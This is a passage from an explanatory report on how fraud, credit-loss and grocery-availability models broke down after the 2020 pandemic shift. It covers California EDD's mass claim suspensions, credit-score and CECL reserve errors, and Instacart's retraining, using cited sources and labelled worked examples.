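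These delays make quick retraining risky. A bank that retrained its model in early April on payments from March would have treated undiscovered thefts as honest purchases and had few reliable labels for the payments it had declined. Amex added features to Gen X so that it could analyse customers' responses to alerts faster, which shortens the delay in identifying false alarms but not missed fraud.

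The same limitation applies to the launch of Gen X. Amex's fraud staff watched for trouble for two weeks, relying on the telephone teams to pass on complaints, and heard of no serious problems. That is decent evidence that the model was not declining many honest customers, but most disputes about missed fraud take longer than two weeks to appear.

### When the review queue overflows

Human review has a fixed capacity, which demand can exceed. In a hypothetical example, a bank's model sends 1,000 payments a day to analysts, of which 100 are fraudulent and 900 are honest but unusual. The bank has ten analysts who can each review 120 payments a day, so they could handle 200 more. For simplicity, the analysts in this example always recognise fraud.

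In lockdown, legitimate but unusual payments triple to 2,700 a day, while fraud does not increase and the bank adds no analysts. The queue now receives 2,800 payments a day, but the analysts can review only 1,200.

If the bank holds every payment until someone has reviewed it, the backlog grows by 1,600 a day. After five days, 8,000 payments are waiting, and a payment that joins the queue then will wait almost a week. If the bank instead releases whatever is left at the end of each day, and the analysts pick payments in no particular order, they review 43% of the queue and catch 43 of the 100 frauds.

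The bank could also raise its threshold, as FICO advised. Suppose this removes 67% of the honest payments from the queue (FICO's figure) and 20% of the fraudulent ones (a guess).

| | Before lockdown | Lockdown, same threshold | Lockdown, higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest payments in the queue, per day | 900 | 2,700 | 891 |
| Fraudulent payments in the queue | 100 | 100 | 80 |
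| Share of the queue that is fraudulent | 10% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Payments reviewed | 1,000 | 1,200 | 971 |
| Frauds caught | 100 | 43 | 80 |

The higher threshold lets 20 frauds through without review, but the analysts catch 80 instead of 43. Raising it is worthwhile as long as fewer than 57 of the 100 frauds fall below the new threshold. The analysts could do slightly better by keeping the old threshold and reviewing the highest scores first, since they would also have time for 229 payments that score below the new threshold.

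Both methods depend on fraud still scoring higher than honest payments, on average. If lockdown had also disrupted the ranking, most frauds could have fallen below the threshold. A bank could check for this by having analysts review a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise release.

The length of the queue is a same-day signal that needs no outcome data, but it doesn't show whether honest customers or thieves are the cause. Mastercard describes the same problem with a tool that monitors its whole network for attacks. A successful promotion can look like an attack and trigger an alarm, and people have to tell the two apart.

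### Fraud against California's unemployment programme

In March 2020, Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people through a temporary programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Employers' payroll reports normally help to confirm that a claimant has lost a job, but the new programme relied entirely on claimants' own declarations (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2022), which made identity theft easy. It was also lucrative, because the programme paid for earlier weeks and every claimant received an additional $600 a week until July.

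California's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million unemployment claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. According to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021), EDD made no substantive change to its fraud detection until late July. It also removed a safeguard by mistake and, from April to August, paid people whose identities it had not confirmed. EDD later judged that about $10.4 billion of the $111 billion it paid between March and December might have gone to fraudsters.

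The department then began freezing accounts in bulk. In September 2020, it had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards without a plan for unfreezing those of honest claimants. By February 2021, only about 5% of the cardholders had confirmed their identity, according to a letter from the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), which oversees the department.

### The suspensions of New Year's Eve

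In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a contractor to screen nearly 10 million claims. KPBS (2022) reported that the software belonged to a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters. The subsidiary was Pondera Solutions, which Thomson Reuters had bought in March 2020. EDD had used a Pondera system before, but the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024) records that the agency stopped in 2016 because the system cost about $2 million a year.

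ABC10, a Sacramento television station, learned from EDD that the screen had flagged about 3.5 million claims. EDD had already disqualified 1.9 million of them, and on New Year's Eve it suspended another 1.4 million without warning.

Paso Robles Daily News' *Nearly 20 million state unemployment claims so far in COVID-19 pandemic* gives EDD's breakdown of the 1.4 million. The department disqualified about 200,000 claimants or sent them a questionnaire about their eligibility, and mailed paper requests to another 100,000. It directed the remaining 1.1 million to ID.me, an online service that checks identity documents. Most later reports refer to this group only. A count in the Pacific Coast Business Times, apparently from February 2021, shows what had become of them:

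| Status | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Identity verified | 409,000 |
| Never opened the message | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
| Started but not finished | 10,000 |

These add up to about 1.01 million, so the count leaves out some of the group.

### How many of the claims were honest

*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, states that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims, or 55%, were eventually confirmed as legitimate. The Senate budget paper puts the share at about 37%, which matches the February 2021 count and is probably out of date.

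Even 55% is likely too low, because people who never answered were not necessarily fraudsters. In discussing a separate estimate of fraud, the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that many workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and that others may have given up after failing to submit documents. If every unconfirmed claim was fraudulent, the screen's positive predictive value in this group was 45%. If only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were fraudulent, it was 6%. The true figure is somewhere between, and EDD cannot narrow the range much without investigating the people who didn't reply.

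The screen as a whole may have done better than this, because the 1.4 million excludes claims EDD had already disqualified, which may have included the most obvious frauds. But disqualification did not prove fraud either. During the pandemic EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims because people had not supplied information it requested, while each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. Of roughly 200,000 workers who appealed, 78% won.

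### How long people waited

EDD began notifying people on 6 January, almost a week after it stopped their payments. Some then had trouble with ID.me. KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021) called its waiting times "notoriously long". As a result, EDD extended its deadline from 10 days to 30.

In its letter, the agency said EDD cleared most claims within two or three days of learning that ID.me had verified the person, and that claims with mismatched names or birth dates took seven to ten days. These figures exclude the time before verification. The Legislative Analyst's Office looked at the whole process and found that people went several weeks without benefits.

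By 16 February, 47 days after the suspensions, ID.me had cleared 415,848 claimants. If similar checks eventually confirmed 600,000, about 184,000 of them waited more than 47 days.

### What the tool scored

EDD did not explain why the screen had flagged legitimate claims. Four weeks after the suspensions, the Legislative Analyst's Office told lawmakers in *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) that it was unclear what information the decision was based on.

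The best available description of Thomson Reuters' fraud-detection software comes from a critic, the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, relies largely on documents from Washington, D.C., where the software was used to look for fraud in food benefits. The software combined benefit records with commercial data such as addresses, associates and social media profiles. It raised alerts for anything unusual and based a risk score from 0 to 100 on their number and severity. One alert flagged people who travelled 25 miles or more to shop at a large store, and another flagged people who checked their card balance 12 or more times a year.

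Neither habit is strong evidence of fraud, since a poor person may check a balance often. However, those rules concern shopping with a benefit card, and California's screen may have used different ones. EPIC's complaint says the company's products "appear to use the same" system, but this is an inference. Thomson Reuters' page for its unemployment product mentions home addresses, phone numbers and incarceration data, which would be more useful than either habit for finding identity theft.

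The company also stated on its website that the software "may not be used as a factor in" establishing eligibility for government benefits. EPIC presents this as an attempt to escape liability under consumer-credit law. It is also the company's clearest statement of how customers should use the scores, and it fits the Washington documents, which describe alerts as conditions that "warrant further review".

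### The shift, the tool or the policy?

The surge in fraud does not by itself explain the false alarms, because more fraud makes each flag more likely to be right. Suppose a screen flags half of all fraudulent claims and 7% of honest ones. If 10% of claims are fraudulent, 44% of its flags are right. If 1% are fraudulent, roughly the usual upper limit for California's regular programme, only 7% of its flags are right. The same screen would therefore have had a much smaller share of correct flags in 2019.

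New kinds of honest claimant could have caused false alarms. Self-employed people had no employer to confirm their work, and many were probably claiming for the first time, so rules based on ordinary claims might have flagged theirs as suspicious. But EDD ran this screen nine months into the pandemic, when both the department and its contractor knew about the new programme. The case therefore differs from those of FICO and Michigan, where changed circumstances made the models outdated within weeks.

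The tool is hard to judge without its criteria. A positive predictive value of up to 45% would be good for an alert that prompts an identity check, and is well above the 12% that Michigan measured for its sepsis alerts. The tool wrongly flagged at least 6% of the claims it examined, but with 10 million claims, that is at least 600,000 people.

EDD's policy did most of the harm, because it stopped payments on every flagged claim before checking whether the claim was genuine. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested giving people 30 days' notice to prove their identity before payments stopped. At an average regular benefit of $330 a week plus the $300 federal supplement then in force, 30 days of payments came to about $2,700 per claim. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still active, the notice period would have given fraudsters about $1.35 billion, much of which the state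 would probably never have recovered. Honest claimants whose payments were stopped could receive the money later, but not in time to pay January's rent.

EDD therefore had a serious reason to act quickly. Nancy Farias, its director, later defended the department's fraud measures and said that people underestimated the amount of identity theft (AP's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*). She was right that there was a lot of fraud. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), from GAO, the federal audit office, found substantial fraud nationwide, though it considered none of the available measures of it fully reliable. For example, EDD estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the state-funded programme by counting people who failed to confirm their identity as fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

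A small trial would have reduced the harm without much delay. In December, EDD could have asked a random sample of 1,000 flagged claimants to verify their identity while still paying them. This would have cost a few million dollars at most. Within a few weeks, EDD would have known the share of genuine claimants to within about 3 percentage points, and that it was well over a third. It could then have suspended the highest-risk claims and sent notices to the rest. The software could apparently have supported this, because the product page that EPIC cites describes high, medium and low risk tiers.

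In January 2021, the State Auditor reported that EDD did not assess whether its many fraud tools worked, and warned that ineffective ones might be delaying payments to honest claimants. Claimants were the first to notice the false alarms, and ABC10 heard from thousands of them from New Year's Day onwards.

### Fraud detection since 2020

California kept Pondera but now uses it to check new claims as people file them, according to EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2023). A flag at that stage delays a first payment, which still hurts honest claimants but doesn't cut off money they already live on. EDD has also begun to assess its fraud tools, as the State Auditor recommended, and its *Fraud Tools Assessment Report* (2023) covers both Pondera and ID.me. EDD's later *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report* describes plans to replace ID.me with another identity service, Socure,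 starting with 10% of unemployment claimants. Amex had also introduced its delayed fraud model to 10% of its customers first.

In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to reject tens of millions of dollars in new spending on fraud prevention, because the tools made it harder for legitimate claimants to get paid. It also noted that nearly all of the fraud had targeted a federal programme that no longer existed.

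Card companies now face another change in how people shop. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that traditional fraud models were not designed for AI agents that buy things for customers. A legitimate agent might compare dozens of unfamiliar shops and pay at three in the morning, which would look suspicious in a human customer's history. This shift will probably be slower than the one in March 2020, so banks should have time to collect disputes and complaints before most of their customers shop this way.

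## Credit models when defaults stopped following unemployment

A bank may need two years to find out whether a borrower will repay, so until then it relies on two kinds of model. A credit score ranks individual borrowers, mainly by how they have handled their debts. A loss model uses an economic forecast to estimate how many loans in a portfolio will default. When US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April, loss models predicted a surge in defaults that never happened. Credit scores rose, even for many people who had stopped paying their mortgages.

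### Payment holidays and credit scores

Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, designed its Risk Score to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within 24 months. The formula is secret, but payment history, the amount owed and credit card utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) matter most.

In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, which changed what a payment record means. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Homeowners with federally backed mortgages could pause their payments for up to a year (forbearance), and the government automatically paused the student loans it held. Lenders may normally report a paused loan as past due. The Act required them to report it as current if the borrower had been up to date when the pause began, and lenders seem to have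 reported some borrowers who were already behind as current too. A borrower listed as "current" could therefore be someone who had lost their job and arranged not to pay.

Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, measured how credit scores changed for households that went a full quarter without reducing their mortgage balance. In 2019, their scores fell by 11 to 14 points, depending on whether they were also behind on other loans. In 2020, the scores of households that did the same under forbearance fell by about 1 point.

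The New York Fed found that the credit scores of homeowners who took mortgage relief rose 14 points on average, compared with 7 for those who did not, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021). Part of this difference probably arose because forbearance was more common among households with low scores, and low scores rose the most. Kowalik and colleagues compared households with similar scores and found that non-payers gained slightly less than payers, by 5 points at most.

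Many lenders use credit score tiers to decide who gets a loan and on what terms, according to the CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*. A few points can therefore matter to a borrower near a boundary. If the subprime tier ends at 620, a borrower whose score rises from 610 to 624 leaves it, possibly without having made a payment.

### Why scores rose

Federal Reserve economists disagree about how much forbearance contributed to the general rise in credit scores. The average household score had been flat at about 712 and gained 7 points between March and September 2020. Goodman and colleagues, at the Board in Washington, think forbearance was the main reason so many borrowers left the subprime tier. Kowalik and colleagues, writing for the Boston Fed, give more weight to lower credit card balances, which fell because people spent less in lockdown and received government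 payments. A 10-point drop in utilisation was associated with a 9-point gain in score, and falling utilisation accounts for 30% to 45% of the rise.

The Boston paper argues that forbearance was not the main cause of the rise in credit scores. Fewer than 2% of households had a paused mortgage and were not paying it. If each of these households had lost 13 points, the average score would still have risen by 4.1 points in the second quarter of 2020, instead of 4.4. This calculation rules out mortgage forbearance as the main cause, but not forbearance in general, because it leaves out student loans, which were paused automatically. Goodman and colleagues found that among low-scoring borrowers, delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans.

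For a lender, the reason a credit score rose matters more than the size of the rise. A borrower who has paid off half a card balance is a better risk than before, at least while the money lasts. A score can also rise because missed payments no longer show, which doesn't make the borrower a better risk.

### Did the scores still work?

Credit models seem to have kept ranking borrowers well. In *Model Risk Under CECL*, Canals-Cerdá (2026) sorted car loans made between 2001 and 2020 into eight risk groups by Equifax score and loan size. The grouping's AUC for defaults within two years stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 in every year, although 2020 was among the lowest.

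The evidence is less clear on whether a given score still meant the same risk. VantageScore, which sells a rival score, argues that it did. Its *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* reports that people scored in September 2020 and followed through 2022 defaulted less often than people with similar scores in 2017 and 2018. But Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* cites a Wall Street Journal report on loans opened in mid-2021, in which borrowers on cards and personal loans fell behind as often as people with scores 25 points lower normally would. For car loans, the gap was 10 points.

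Both findings can be right. VantageScore followed everyone with a score, through a period when much of the government support was still in place. The Journal's figures cover only people who took out new loans, and who then faced rising prices and interest rates. CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* attributes part of the increase to lenders taking on more risk. About 8% of cards opened in 2016 became delinquent within four years, while cards opened in 2021 took just over two years, until 2023, to reach the same rate.

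Rising scores also distorted the statistics that lenders use to check them. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan*, report that the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. Many of the safer subprime borrowers had moved up a tier, so those who remained were riskier on average. By the third quarter of 2023, borrowers were behind on 15.2% of subprime car-loan balances, compared with 12% at the end of 2019. With borrowers grouped by their late-2019 scores instead, the 2023 figure was only 10.4%. The overall rate was 3.5% either way. Some of the gap would exist in any period, because a four-year-old score predicts default less well than a recent one. Still, a bank that tracked only its subprime delinquency rate would have seen an increase that came partly from borrowers changing tiers.

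### A loss model with invented numbers

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of car loans and loses half the balance whenever a borrower defaults. It has fitted a model to past years in which average unemployment ranged from 3.5% to 10%:

default rate over the next year = 2% × 1.16^(U − 3.5)

U is the average unemployment rate, in percent, over that year. Each extra point of unemployment raises predicted defaults by 16%. In April 2020, the bank's economists forecast average unemployment of 10%. Unemployment actually averages 8%, and because of government support only 1.5% of the loans default.

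| | Unemployment | Default rate | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, before the pandemic | 3.5% | 2.0% | $10.0 million |
| Model, with the April forecast | 10% | 5.2% | $26.2 million |
| Model, with the true unemployment rate | 8% | 3.9% | $19.5 million |
| What happened | 8% | 1.5% | $7.5 million |

The April prediction is $18.7 million too high. A perfect unemployment forecast would have removed $6.7 million of that error. The other $12 million comes from the model, because 8% unemployment no longer led to as many defaults as it used to. Canals-Cerdá describes this as an omitted-variable problem. Defaults depend on the loans, the economy and government assistance, but the models included only the first two because assistance to individuals on this scale had no precedent in the data.

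### Predicted and actual losses

Canals-Cerdá ran the same kind of test on real data, giving a model the true unemployment figures so that any remaining error had to come from the model. He fitted it to car loans that US banks and credit unions made from 2001 to 2017, and used it to predict defaults over the nine quarters after each loan began. The predictions matched actual defaults reasonably well for loans made up to 2018. For loans whose first nine quarters overlapped with the pandemic, the model predicted a dramatic rise in defaults that didn't happen.

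A version without economic inputs, which used only the riskiness of each year's borrowers, came much closer. But dropping unemployment from the models would have been a mistake in the previous crisis. When Canals-Cerdá ran a similar comparison on credit cards, the model with unemployment fitted slightly better in normal times and reacted faster in the recession of 2007 to 2009. It did much worse only in the pandemic, and nobody could have known in advance which kind of crisis was coming.

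Forecasts made at the time were also too high. On 24 March 2020, the credit union trade association CUNA forecast that its members would write off loans at a rate of 0.75% in the third quarter. The actual rate was 0.38%, down from 0.55% a year earlier (CU Times, 2020). Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) call the shortfall "missing defaults". Past experience with unemployment near 15% implied much more distress, but delinquency rates fell from 3% to 1.8%.

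The Federal Reserve (2022) found that many car loans to people with low credit scores were never made during the pandemic. Because such borrowers account for most delinquencies, their absence may have lowered the delinquency rate beyond the effect of support for borrowers. This input shift would have lowered defaults even if unemployment had kept its old effect.

The errors were costly because of an accounting change. On 1 January 2020, most large and mid-sized US banks adopted a standard called Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL), which requires them to set money aside for all the losses they expect over a loan's life. The older method counted only losses that were already probable. Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021), in *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, compared banks on the two standards. With reserves at the end of 2019 set to 100, their figures give:

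| | Banks using CECL | Banks using the old method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2020 | 137 | 100 |
| June 2020 | 213 | 132 |
| June 2021 | 164 | 132 |

Actual write-offs fell to record lows over the same period. High reserves in June 2020 were not necessarily a mistake, since a bank can sensibly prepare for a loss that doesn't occur. Canals-Cerdá's test is stronger evidence against the models, because it shows large errors even with hindsight about the economy.

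### What British banks reported

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the survey that New America cited on fraud. About 35% of banks surveyed in August 2020 said the pandemic had harmed the performance of machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew think the likely reason is that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance forced banks to recalibrate these models along with their traditional ones.

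The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports on a survey of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% is roughly nine banks. Banks could describe the effect only as small or large, so the survey doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost. It may also understate the problem for credit models, because by August 2020 hardly any loan made during the pandemic had existed long enough to default. Some of the banks that reported no harm may not have known about it yet.

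### Correcting the model by hand

Bank managers adjusted their models' output up or down instead of waiting for better models. American banks call such an adjustment an overlay, and British regulators call it a post-model adjustment. Canals-Cerdá reviewed annual reports and earnings calls from ten large US banks and found that they relied heavily on these adjustments. Many were reluctant to count the full benefit of government support because they feared it was only delaying losses. Levy and Daly (2020) reported in *COVID-19*, written for the American Bankers Association's journal, that many banks were still struggling to project losses in November 2020.

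In the invented bank, the model's loss estimate has risen by $16.2 million, from $10 million to $26.2 million. One manager thinks support will prevent half of the additional defaults, so she subtracts $8.1 million and reserves $18.1 million. Another thinks payment holidays only delay defaults beyond the model's one-year horizon, so he adds $5 million and reserves $31.2 million. Both positions were reasonable in April 2020, yet they differ by $13.1 million, which is more than the bank's entire reserve before the pandemic.

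The best argument for overlays is that managers knew about government support that the model could not account for. Congress had just sent money to households and let them pause their mortgages, and banks had no past data from which to estimate the effect. Rebuilding the model would also have been slow. Canals-Cerdá cites a report that US banks take 12 weeks on average just to validate a model of the most important kind. Lowering the estimate to reflect government support turned out to move it in the right direction.

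Critics can answer that knowing which direction to adjust doesn't tell a bank how much to adjust. An overlay has no track record, and a manager who wants steadier profits can choose one that produces them. Canals-Cerdá cites research that found more accounting noise and reporting bias at banks using CECL. He also argues that relying heavily on adjustments is a sign of weakness in the system, because it happens in a crisis, when confidence in the reserves matters most.

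Adjusting the output was sound, I would be tempted to say, but the amounts were largely guesses.

If banks published each quarter's raw model output beside the adjusted figure, outsiders could compare both with the losses that followed and see whether the adjustments helped.

### Could a monitor have come first?

Lenders could not check their models against repayment outcomes at first, because a borrower who took out a loan in March 2020 could not be 90 days behind until the summer. The full 24-month result was not available until March 2022. Payment holidays lengthened the delay, because a borrower who would normally have fallen behind in May still counted as current.

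Staff acted on the news instead. CUNA issued its forecast less than two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In May 2020, FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) set out how lenders might report paused loans, so the industry knew that its data were about to change. Equifax simulated how payment relief would affect its score and the score's predictive power. Lenders do not seem to have fully trusted the higher scores either. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants with low scores became much less likely to obtain new credit early in the pandemic, and that banks tightened their standards. Distrust of the scores could explain this, but so could fear of unemployment.

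The usual statistical checks would have added little. Many lenders track their scores with the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved, but the average score rose by only 7 points in six months. A check for unusual inputs would have flagged unemployment, which reached 28.5% in Nevada in April, but that figure came out in May, when the job losses were already common knowledge.

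One less common check could have been more useful. Kowalik and colleagues looked for hidden non-payers by finding loans that were reported as current but whose balance had not fallen for three months. In September 2020, 5.2% of households with one mortgage fit this pattern, as did about 10% of those in the lowest quarter of credit scores. A bank knows which of its own customers have a payment holiday, but it can't reliably see this for other lenders' customers, because lenders don't have to use the codes that mark forbearance on a credit report.

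The second check is to run a loss model with economic inputs beside one without them. In the invented bank, the two loss estimates would have differed by $16.2 million as soon as the economists entered their April forecast, before a single loan had defaulted. Managers could not have told from the gap which model to trust, but they would have seen how much depended on the old link between unemployment and default. They could then have used early arrears to narrow the range over the summer. Canals-Cerdá recommends tracking arrears separately for risky and safe borrowers, because the model's errors differed between the two groups. But low arrears in July would not have been proof that support had prevented defaults rather than postponed them.

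### What supervisors expect now

The Bank of England concluded from its survey that banks needed more continuous monitoring instead of occasional validation. In its follow-up, *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), firms named continuous review among their main lessons. They rated 34% of their machine-learning applications in credit as critical to the business.

Overlays remain routine five years after the first lockdowns, and British supervisors still write to banks about them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sends their finance chiefs a letter each year on IFRS 9, the international counterpart of CECL. The 2024 letter called it crucial that banks question whether their adjustments are complete, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2024). The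 next letter, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025), stressed recognising changes in credit risk in good time. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025), today's risks differ from those the models were built to capture, and banks are partway through multi-year plans to rebuild the models.

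American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to check whether a model still performs as products, clients and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a new model. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

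Both sets of expectations leave open what banks should do with the pandemic years in their training data. Some banks left them out, while others kept them and corrected the results by hand. For the invented bank, a curve fitted only to 2019 and 2020 would predict 6% fewer defaults for each extra percentage point of unemployment. That would be dangerous in a recession without government support. Leaving out the pandemic years would restore the old curve, which would again predict too many defaults if the government stepped in. Older data may also not suit current borrowers. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that recent car loans were still becoming delinquent more often than loans made before the pandemic.

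## Predicting what is on the grocery shelf

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to estimate what is on supermarket shelves because it owns none of the stock. Customers order from local supermarkets through its app, and contract workers called shoppers collect the items and deliver them. Instacart can learn within hours whether a prediction was right, as electricity forecasters can, while a lender may wait two years. In March 2020 the model's estimates became much less reliable.

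### How an item gets its score

Instacart counts the same carton of eggs in two stores as two items. For each item, Instacart's model estimates the probability that a shopper will find it. The training data come from the shoppers, who either scan an item into the cart or mark it "not found". Best Practice AI's *Instacart predicts availability of 200 million grocery items every 30 minutes* reproduces the company's description from before the pandemic, in which every ordered item is one training example. An item marked "not found" may still be in stock. If a store moves the chips next to the salsa, for example, a shopper may not find them.

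*Predictive Inventory Availability* (Rao, Prasad and Stanley, 2019), an Instacart patent application, lists possible inputs for predicting whether an item is in stock, including the time since a shopper last found it, the time since one last failed to find it, its popularity, its department, the hour and the day of the week. Retailers also send stock data, but typically only once a day, and their records are poor. *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check* (Danker) cites a study in which as many as 60% of inventory records were inaccurate.

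When an item's score is low, the app asks the customer to choose a replacement in advance, as Instacart explains in a series on how it handles an order. It hides some items with very low scores and uses the scores to send shoppers to better-stocked stores. The patent application also describes the app telling a shopper who can't find a high-scoring item to keep looking. If the score were outdated, the shopper would waste time at an empty shelf, but the application doesn't show that Instacart ever introduced this feature.

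### A fall from 93% to 61%

Vanian (2020) reported in Fortune (*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*) that Instacart's model for predicting what is on the grocery shelf became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March, as customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese. Engineers realized they needed to retrain the model when a metric the company used to evaluate it dropped from 93% to 61%.

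The metric was probably the "found rate", which Bloomberg Businessweek's *Instacart's Frantic Dash From Grocery App to Essential Service* defines as how often an exact item is on the shelf where it should be. The article gives almost the same figures, above 90% in normal times and 60% in late March. If offering an item for sale counts as predicting that it is there, the found rate is the positive predictive value of that prediction. A customer who orders ten items can expect less than one to be missing at a found rate of 93%, and about four at 61%.

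However, the found rate depends on the shelves as well as the model. Suppose shoppers find 61% of the ordered items. If the model gave those items an average score of 90%, it was overconfident by 29 percentage points. If the average score was 61%, the model was well calibrated, and customers were ordering scarce items in the hope of getting them. Instacart said in a July 2023 engineering post that the gap between predicted availability and what shoppers found grew during the pandemic. So the model got worse, but outsiders can't calculate by how much because the company hasn't published the scores.

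The model probably failed because the relationship between an item's recent history and whether a shopper would find it had changed. In normal times, an item missing on Monday evening might well be back on Tuesday morning, and one found an hour ago is probably still there. During panic buying, neither pattern was reliable. Inexperienced shoppers may also have lowered the share of items found. Instacart's workforce grew from 180,000 to 500,000 in eight weeks, and newcomers who don't know a store will miss some items that are in stock.

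### Who noticed first?

Managers saw demand change well before the found rate collapsed. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, by mid-February they had noticed a surge in orders for canned vegetables, toilet paper, powdered milk and hand sanitiser at warehouse stores such as Costco, and the surge spread to ordinary supermarkets a week later. This warning from the inputs came about a month before the date Vanian gives for the availability model's decline, but no account mentions anyone adjusting the model in response.

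Shoppers must have seen the empty shelves before the metric fell, because the metric counts their own marks. There is no record of whether any of them alerted the engineers directly. Customers were complaining by 27 March, when *Instacart workers plan a big nationwide strike on Monday for coronavirus protection* (Abril, 2020) described a 70-year-old woman in Texas who ordered 15 items, all of which were out of stock except a can of vegetable juice. It is unclear whether customers or engineers noticed first, because none of the accounts gives the date of the first complaint or the date the engineers began retraining.

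The start date of the decline is also uncertain. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview from spring 2020, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf dates a drop of nearly 30% in items found to the beginning of March, about two weeks earlier than Vanian does.

In principle, the metric could have given a very early warning. Instacart had more than a million marks a day, and even with a million, chance alone would move a 93% found rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. Weekly shopping patterns cause larger swings, but a lasting drop of even a few points should have been obvious within days. The metric's advantage over Michigan's sepsis alerts is that each mark is also an outcome, so a falling found rate shows that customers are already getting worse service.

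That speed depends on quick deliveries. During the crisis some orders took 13 days to arrive, so a shopper could not check the availability shown at the time of the order until almost two weeks later. Schaaf told Bloomberg Businessweek that predicting so far ahead was "really difficult".

### Training on days instead of weeks

Instacart changed the model in three ways. One was to train it on a shorter period of data. According to Vanian, the period went from several weeks to up to ten days. Schaaf says it went from 30 days to one week, or even three days.

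The company also updated its scores every hour. Vanian says the interval had been three hours, while Schaaf's statement that the rate doubled implies two. Unlike retraining, rescoring feeds the latest marks into the same formula, so it can register that an item has just sold out but can't correct a wrong assumption about when the item will return. Moving from three hours to one cuts the average age of a score from 90 minutes to 30. The real gain was probably smaller because, according to another Instacart engineering post, new information took several hours to get from its source to the scores in use under the old system.

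Instacart's third change was to retune the model's hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. In a model built from decision trees, for example, engineers can limit the number of questions in each tree. Vanian doesn't report which settings Instacart changed.

Shortening the training period makes the data more current but leaves less of it. Suppose shoppers used to find a brand of toilet paper 95% of the time, but ten days ago the rate fell to 50%. Customers at one store order it four times a day. A second item there had the same drop, but customers order it only once every five days. An analyst estimates each item's current found rate by averaging its found and not-found records over some period. The typical error below is the root-mean-square gap between that average and the true 50%, in percentage points.

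| Period used | Popular item: marks | Popular item: typical error | Slow item: marks | Slow item: typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 120 | 30 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 days | 40 | 8 | 2 | 35 |
| 3 days | 12 | 14 | 0 or 1 | No useful estimate |

For the popular item, the 30-day average is about 80%, because two-thirds of the marks come from before the change. A ten-day average removes this error. A three-day average is worse again, because 12 marks are too few to average out chance. For the slow item, even the outdated 30-day average is slightly better than an estimate from two marks.

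The real model has an advantage over this analyst because it learns from all items together, so it can use data on similar items to make predictions about a slow-selling one. Instacart also had far more data than usual. In its introduction to the interview with Schaaf, the company said order volume was 500% above the previous year's. If that means six times as many orders, ten days in spring 2020 produced about as many as 60 days had a year earlier.

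Training on a longer period of data sometimes gives better predictions. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) describes a model that DoorDash, a restaurant delivery company, uses to predict orders in each area for each half hour. The model severely underpredicted demand when restrictions began. Reducing the share of pre-pandemic data either made little difference or made the predictions worse, but extending the training data from eight weeks to a year improved them significantly. One probable reason is that the model's inputs already included demand on recent days, so it could adjust to a new level of demand while still using older patterns. By then, a full year of data also included the turbulent spring, which a recent eight-week period might have missed.

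### What the recovery shows

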